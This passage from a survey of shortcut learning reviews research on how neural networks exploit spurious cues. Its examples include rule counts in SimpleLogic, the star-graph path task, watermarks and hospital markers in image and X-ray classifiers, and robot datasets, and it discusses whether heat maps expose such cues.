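For 80 rules it is about 7. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they needed, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They balanced the answers for problems with up to 80 rules, which covered 90% of the problems.

A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, up from 57.3%. The BERT trained on the original rules-first data scored 88.3% on balanced six-step problems, down from 95.5%. The second model had therefore used the number of rules as a cue, though this cue explains only part of its success.

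Several cues together predict the answer better than any one of them, which makes them more expensive to remove:

| Problems in the rules-first sample with | Share "true" | Minimum factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a certain average rule length | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, that average length and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The table alone doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' inference that removing all such cues jointly is computationally infeasible. A factor of 55.6 means generating about 31 million problems, fewer than the 56 million they estimated for balancing the rule count alone up to 110 rules. Still, if every further cue tripled the number of problems needed, ten more would multiply it by 59,000, so generating random problems and discarding most of them won't work for long lists of cues.

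But a program can also generate balanced data from the start. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* for satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. They added random conditions until no choice worked, then negated one term in the last condition so that a solution existed again. The two versions have opposite answers but the same number of variables, the same number of conditions and the same condition lengths, so none of these counts can predict the answer, alone or in combination.

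The same trick would work for SimpleLogic. In the problem above, changing "If frail and long and fancy, then disgusted" to "If frail and long and helpless, then disgusted" changes the answer from "false" to "true" but keeps the numbers of facts, rules and conditions the same. Subtler cues might remain, such as the number of rules whose conditions are all facts.

Selsam and colleagues' network, which passed information between variables and conditions, correctly classified 85% of new problems with 40 variables. For 70% of the satisfiable ones, the researchers could read a working solution from its internal vectors, which is good evidence that it searched for solutions. But when they trained an LSTM on such problems, which lack easy cues, it did no better than chance even on its training data.

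Removing every cue would also remove what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of four short reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but every pair of words does, so balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn. The correct answer to a logic problem likewise depends on a combination of features in the text, so a dataset in which no combination predicts the label can't teach logic. Designers have to identify and remove the cues that can disagree with the intended rule, and keep the rest. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing can ever remove enough cues without removing too many. Zhang and colleagues have thus shown that filtering random samples is a poor way to teach exact reasoning, but they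 haven't ruled out that some other dataset could teach it.

### The star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding task in which several arms of equal length extend from a centre. The network receives all the connections in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm (the goal), and must write the path between them. If the centre is 7, the goal is 8, and the arms are 7–4–9–2, 7–1–5–8 and 7–6–3–0, the correct path is 7, 1, 5, 8.

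The only real decision is the first step. One can make it by working backwards: 8 comes after 5, and 5 comes after 1, so the path has to start with 1. Language models normally train by teacher forcing, which means that when they predict each token, they see the correct earlier tokens and not their own attempts:

| Path so far, as given in training | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
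| 7 | 1 | Trace the arm back from 8 to the centre |
| 7, 1 | 5 | Find the connection that leads outwards from 1 |
| 7, 1, 5 | 8 | Find the connection that leads outwards from 5, or copy the goal |

After the first step, the network can find each next node without using the goal. It can look up the last node in the list of connections and copy what follows, much as an induction head does. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, because the network gets the next step from the part of the answer its "teacher" has already supplied.

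They argue that the cheat also makes the first step harder to learn. Predicting the later nodes could have trained the network to trace the arm backwards, but once it predicts them by lookup, they provide no further training signal. Only the first node still provides feedback, and a procedure that gets four of the five backward steps right does no better than one that gets none right. With ten candidate operations for each step, only one of 100,000 possible procedures is correct. The argument is informal, and they note an exception. If the network tends to use the same operation at every step, it has only ten procedures to try.

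Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba on 200,000 graphs each, until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks were at best about as accurate as picking an arm at random. When the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, at least 95.9% of the time, except on graphs with 20 arms.

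The network's accuracy depends heavily on how it is tested. With five arms and four nodes to predict, a network that guesses the first node and looks up the rest gets 80% of the nodes right on average if it sees the correct earlier nodes, as in training. If it has to write the path itself, only 20% of its paths are right. Unlike the shortcuts in SNLI, which pass an ordinary test, this one fails once the network no longer sees the correct earlier nodes.

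### Reversed order and several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. One was to have the network write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step is a simple lookup. The other, teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless symbol, so that the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. For GPT-2 Large, the larger transformer, the shares of correct paths were:

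| Graph | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Reversing the path works very well, but someone has to know in advance which order makes the task easy. Teacherless training doesn't require that knowledge, and on graphs with five arms the network learned the last nodes first, as one would expect if it worked backwards from the goal. But networks trained this way often failed to fit even the training data. The smaller transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none.

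Other ways of looking further ahead have had mixed results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares six training methods on star graphs. With five arms of length five, only a method that also predicts the order of the coming tokens reached perfect accuracy. Predicting four tokens at once failed. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, can solve the task almost perfectly. But their training was unstable, because it covers all orders and only the reverse order gives a robust signal.

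### Whether the shortcut is the cause

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the original explanation. Frydenlund confirmed that ordinary training fails, even on graphs with nine nodes, but found several small changes that let the same kind of model learn the task. Some of these changes block the lookup, for example by hiding part of the correct path during training, but others leave it available. When the goal could be any node on an arm, not just its end, or when arms varied in length, the models could still predict later nodes by lookup, yet they also learned to choose the right arm.

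Frydenlund's explanation is that these changes provide easier versions of the same problem. A goal two steps from the centre teaches the network a short backward search, which it can then extend. In the original task, every example requires the full search. Another experiment suggests the choice between arms isn't the main difficulty. The models had to write down the first and last node of every arm before giving the path. In most runs they could name an arm's first node but not find its last, even though finding it doesn't require choosing between arms.

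These results refute the broad claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of planning. They don't give a reliable method for teaching it, because all of the changes stopped working as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund tested at most five arms. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still describes the original task as one that models fail to learn from the plain next-token objective, however much data they train on.

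*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed the later nodes and trained models to predict only the first, which leaves nothing to look up. A model counted as successful if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms. By that measure, a small transformer learned the task for arms of three nodes but not four, and fine-tuned versions of two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, learned it for five but not six. So a network can fail without any shortcut, because a single answer gives too little feedback on a long chain of steps. This supports the second half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument and is also compatible with Frydenlund's.

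The larger models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. They learned nothing when trained on graphs with arms of six, seven or eight nodes, but after training on shallower graphs, the best of them beat chance on arms of eight nodes.

Xu and colleagues also examined the small transformer's attention. With three or more arms, successful networks put much more attention on the correct arm than an even spread would give, and their attention moved backwards from the goal through successive layers. Networks that failed spread their attention evenly. With two arms, however, about half the attention went to the correct arm both in a network that had learned the task and in one that hadn't. The researchers suggest that the successful network checked one arm and chose the other by elimination. They did not disable any attention heads, so the attention maps are only suggestive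 evidence of a backward search.

### Models that reason in writing

Current language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which removes much of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward search first, the models solved arms of 20 nodes, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates. This is essentially the reversed-path remedy, followed by the answer in the usual order. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 beat chance only up to seven nodes, even with worked examples in its prompt. Researchers still use the star graph as a hard exercise for reinforcement learning. In the version in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), the model must output the path itself, with no built-in way to backtrack, and a path with even one wrong node earns no reward.

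Written reasoning also seems to help with logic. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tested models on satisfiability problems and found that accuracy fell on the hardest ones, where statistical cues are largely absent. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did much better than the others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its written steps resembled a search that tries a value and backtracks when that value fails.

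SimpleLogic itself is no longer hard for the best models. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, generated new problems of this type with up to 11 steps, then made a second set in which strings of random characters replaced the adjectives:

| Model | Ordinary adjectives | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
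| BERT, fine-tuned | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 73% | 53% |

GPT-5 made no mistakes on either set of 3,600 problems. A model can't get that score by counting rules or facts, because those counts never fully determine the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse when the adjectives were renamed. Renaming doesn't change the logic, so the drop suggests that its method depended on familiar words. But Roy and colleagues recorded an answer as "false" if they couldn't read it after five attempts, so formatting problems may account for some of the errors.

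The small fine-tuned models still have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found. Roy and colleagues trained them on problems of up to seven steps with ordinary adjectives. On new problems with ordinary adjectives, their average accuracy fell from about 90% on the shortest problems to 50% on the longest. When random characters replaced the adjectives, average accuracy was already down to about 50% at four steps.

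## Photographs and X-rays: background cues, and whether heat maps reveal them

Image classifiers can learn shortcuts from anything the pictures of one class have in common, including traces in the pixels that people cannot see. Heat maps have exposed several of these shortcuts, and worked best when the cue was a visible object in one place or when the researchers already suspected it.

### The photographer's tag

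Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of a photograph by their edges, summarises the descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up the results with learned weights. The two classifiers were about equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

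To see what each relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and passes it back through the calculation until every pixel has a share. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and unit $j$ has the share $R_j$, then unit $i$ gets

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

For example, if a unit has a share of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. The heat map colours each pixel by its final share.

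On one horse photograph, the network's heat map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tags were there because the collection's makers had downloaded the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark.

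Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the finding by editing pictures. Erasing the tag stopped the Fisher vector classifier from detecting the horse but hardly changed the network's output. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse", which it had not done without the tag. The meadow may also have contributed, since this classifier relies heavily on backgrounds.

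The tag can't account for the classifier's whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs don't have one. To find out what else the classifier used, the researchers grouped its heat maps by similarity. Two groups highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third highlighted a horse and rider, and a fourth highlighted hurdles and other things found at riding competitions.

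The neural network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels along the border. On aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network relied on it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut, and only the automatic grouping revealed it.

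### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medicine, a cue can come from combining the records of several hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

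A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It did better on the first test because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections but only 20% of the other X-rays. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital does not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

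The difference in pneumonia rates was partly real and partly due to labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

A network trained to identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time for each hospital. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to indicate left or right was especially useful, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

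To show that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every sample had the same overall rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
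| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. These results don't show that combining hospitals is harmful in itself. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while those trained on one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. Its score on X-rays from its training hospitals was inflated, but it was probably no worse than the others elsewhere.

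### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had at least some X-rays with pneumonia and some without. Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 were trained on data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. One of the researchers who audited such systems called this "worst-case confounding" in a news report from the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). A network trained on such data can get every training label right by recognising the source.

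DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the usual set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negatives came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used, which ends in 2015. Networks trained on these data did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help.

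Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on images from elsewhere. This was supposed to be the better dataset because all its images came from one region, but the negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

Heat maps for the first set of networks sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues tested two suspected cues by editing images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied those for the negative image by about a million, far larger changes than random patches typically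 caused. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could use the cues but not how often the cues determined the prediction.

*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports an even clearer failure in a network that had learned to separate COVID-19 X-rays from healthy ones in the NIH collection. When the healthy X-rays came from another collection, the network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but none of the healthy people. It had apparently learned what NIH images look like and classified all others as COVID-19.

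Like any shifted test, a test at a new hospital reveals only the cues that change. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in data from new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network that uses sex as a cue will pass. Zech and colleagues give a similar example for a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

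In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This removes the perfect link between hospital and diagnosis, but the pneumonia results show that this step isn't enough. The share of positive images also has to be similar across hospitals, or the analysis has to correct for the difference.

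### Why colour can beat shape

A correlation between a cue and the right answer makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why a network prefers the shortcut to a better rule. Researchers often study this preference with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In a common version, the colour matches the right answer in 90% of the training images. A network that uses shape could score 100% on these images and one that uses only colour 90%, yet networks tend to learn colour first.

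Early in training, a model can rely more on colour than on shape even when shape predicts the label perfectly and colour does not. Suppose each image is described by two numbers. Shape is 1 or −1 and always equals the label. Colour is 3 or −3, because changing the colour alters an image more than changing the digit does, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The model predicts $w_c c+w_s s$, where $c$ is colour and $s$ is shape, and both weights start at zero. In the first training step, each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label, which is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 for colour and 1 for shape. Because the colour input is also three times as large, colour then influences the prediction about seven times as much as shape.

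More training can correct this, because the weights that minimise the squared error are 0 for colour and 1 for shape. But people write the same digit in different ways, so suppose both numbers also vary at random, with a variance of 1. This variation hides much of the small shape signal but little of the large colour signal, so the best weights are now about 0.17 for colour and 0.30 for shape. In a typical image with the wrong colour, colour contributes −0.51 and shape 0.30, so the model gives the wrong answer even after training has finished.

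Lim, Kim and Moon prove a more general version in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). They divide what a network learns into features, each with a number $\lambda$ that measures how strongly the training data vary along it. After training for a time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error along a feature is $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ times the original. If $\lambda$ is 10 for colour and 1 for shape, the error along colour has fallen to 5% of its original value when the error along shape is still at 74%. They also show that variation within the groups of images keeps the shortcut influential after training.

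Their proofs assume a linear network, a squared-error loss and data in bell-shaped clusters, most of which fit the shortcut. They found similar patterns in experiments with nonlinear networks on Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label in 95% of images, and on photographs of birds and faces.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) tracked the process on Colored MNIST. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the preference for colour, as the small calculation would suggest. Training on fewer images at a time weakened it. The paper's theory explains the second effect by treating the training examples as players in a game, whose strategies strengthen one part of the network or another. It assumes that there is only one shortcut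 and one correct feature, and that the network already contains a separate part for each. Real networks may not be divided this way, so the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

The X-ray data fit this account, since Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did. The horse tag fits less well because it covers only a small part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the Fisher vector classifier learned to use the tag partly because the classifier describes each part of the picture separately, which makes a mark that always appears in the same corner easy to pick out. The neural network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and already had better ways of recognising a horse.

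### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible, such as the faint patterns that a camera's model and settings, and the file's compression, leave in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied why image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors for other programs to use, carry information about these patterns. They suspected this was because people photograph different subjects in different ways. Among 40 million web images with camera data, for example, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A dataset of web images collected by subject will also contain such correlations.

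To test this, they compressed every ImageNet picture with one of 22 settings. In one version of the data, they chose the setting at random. In others, they assigned each class a setting and applied it to a growing share of that class's pictures. The stronger this link, the more the compression interfered with object recognition. With strong links, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training data. Although the researchers had manipulated only the compression, the networks also became better at identifying the make of the camera, apparently because they had become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

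The researchers controlled the link, so this is good causal evidence. In ordinary ImageNet the link is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the strongest effects in the experiment are larger than those in practice. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and turning some grey during training greatly reduced the sensitivity. The sensitivity can also be useful, since it partly explains why some encoders are good at recognising AI-generated images.

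### Robots and merged datasets

Robot training data have the same weakness as the COVID-19 collections, because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings. In a simulator, they tested three robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different parts of the training data, and the policies evidently responded to the scene's appearance and not to the instruction.

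The researchers reproduced the problem on a real robot with a policy named π0. They trained it further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

Their theory measures how much an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a relevant one, such as the task. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the measure is

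$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets, in bits. The formula assumes that viewpoint and task are independent within each sub-dataset. With one viewpoint and one task in each, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint reveals everything. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to a third.

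The fall overstates what variety alone can do, though. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies with certainty which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which gives exactly one bit of information about the task. The measure falls only because there is now more to know. Removing the cue requires the sub-datasets to overlap, so that the same viewpoint occurs with tasks from both. For this case, Xing and colleagues give a second formula, with an upper limit that falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

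They also ran controlled experiments in a simulator. Two sub-datasets each had their own range of viewpoints and object positions, and the test combined the viewpoints of one with the positions of the other. They conclude that shortcuts come partly from too little variety within the sub-datasets and partly from too little overlap between them. When new recordings are impractical, existing ones can be altered to make the sub-datasets more varied and more alike. With carefully chosen alterations, π0 relied less on shortcuts and performed better in new situations, both in simulation and on a real robot.

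### A shortcut spread over many layers

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, researchers might be able to find and remove it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts were confined this way, using three image datasets with known cues, such as a faint digit in the corner that matches the class. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, trained some blocks on data with the cue and the rest on clean data, then measured errors on clean test images.

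Suppose a network's error rate is 5% after clean training and 45% after training with the cue. If the rate is 15% when only the first three blocks learn from the data with the cue, those blocks account for 10 of the 40 additional percentage points. In the experiments, no single block accounted for the whole increase, and the blocks' separate contributions generally didn't add up to 100% of it, so the blocks must interact. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the cue, and later layers mostly by losing the features that would have identified the object.

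This held for convolutional networks and for an image transformer, but the division between layers varied a lot with the dataset and the network's design. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that a remedy aimed at particular layers can work in general. The result is also a reason not to expect one layer's attention map to show a shortcut. The map might show where the cue enters, but not that later layers had stopped using the object's shape.

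### When nobody suspects the cue

The horse tag was a favourable case for heat maps. It appeared in so many horse photographs that someone who looked at 20 at random would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. It was also a visible object in one corner and clearly not part of a horse, so a heat map only had to draw attention to it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained convolutional networks to judge the age of bones in hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they gave one class an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a slightly blurred background). They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. They compared these networks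 with ones for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then applied four heat-map methods based on gradients. When an image contained the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it did mark it. But the maps often marked it for the other networks too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on the dog photographs:

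| Heat-map method | Networks that relied on the tag | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the networks that ignored the tag had maps slightly closer to the ideal. Someone looking at such a map could not have told whether the network had the shortcut. The two kinds of network were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, but the difference was still modest (0.65 and 0.56 for plain gradients). All four methods did poorly on the blurred background.

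A user who doesn't know about the cue may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of both kinds of network on such images. For guided backpropagation the maps were fairly similar, at 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag, so they would hardly have helped a user notice the shortcut. For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers' own rule of thumb treats as weak. Their conclusion that these maps gave no sign of the shortcut is therefore less certain than it sounds. But a user normally has no sound network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

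The more practical evidence comes from their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of them knew that there might be misleading cues and others didn't. Besides heat maps, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user names, and a list of the training images that had most influenced the answer. The median ratings were:

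| Explanation shown | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Network with shortcut, not warned | Network with shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only participants who clearly rejected the network with the shortcut were those who had a warning and saw TCAV results. However, even among people with no warning, heat maps lowered that network's median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound network's rating. They seem to have raised some doubt, though too little for most people to reject a faulty classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be able to reveal unknown cues.

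A heat map shows where a cue is, so it helps little when the cue is spread across the image. In the pneumonia study, nearly three quarters of the regions in an X-ray revealed which hospital it came from. Traces of the camera can likewise run through the pixels that show the animal in a photograph. If a classifier used those traces, its heat map might still mark the animal, and so look like evidence that the classifier had learned the intended rule.

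Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient methods on convolutional networks, so their figures don't apply directly to the attention maps of image transformers. But there is little reason to expect attention maps to do better. As with the cows on grass, the model could be using a patch with a large attention weight for the animal, the background or the compression of the file. In the factory photographs, the rollout maps that marked the defects best were not the best guide to what the model relied on.

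Looking at many maps together seems more promising than looking closely at a few. Grouping heat maps revealed the padding around the aeroplanes, which people had missed. Janizek similarly says in the Allen School report that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. Lim and colleagues instead split a network's output into the features described in their theory and drew a separate heat map for each. The maps for the features that networks learn fastest highlighted the artificial patch in one dataset and the background behind the birds in another. A user could look at those maps first without having a particular cue in mind. But the researchers already knew the cues, and did not test whether someone who didn't know them would recognise what the maps showed.
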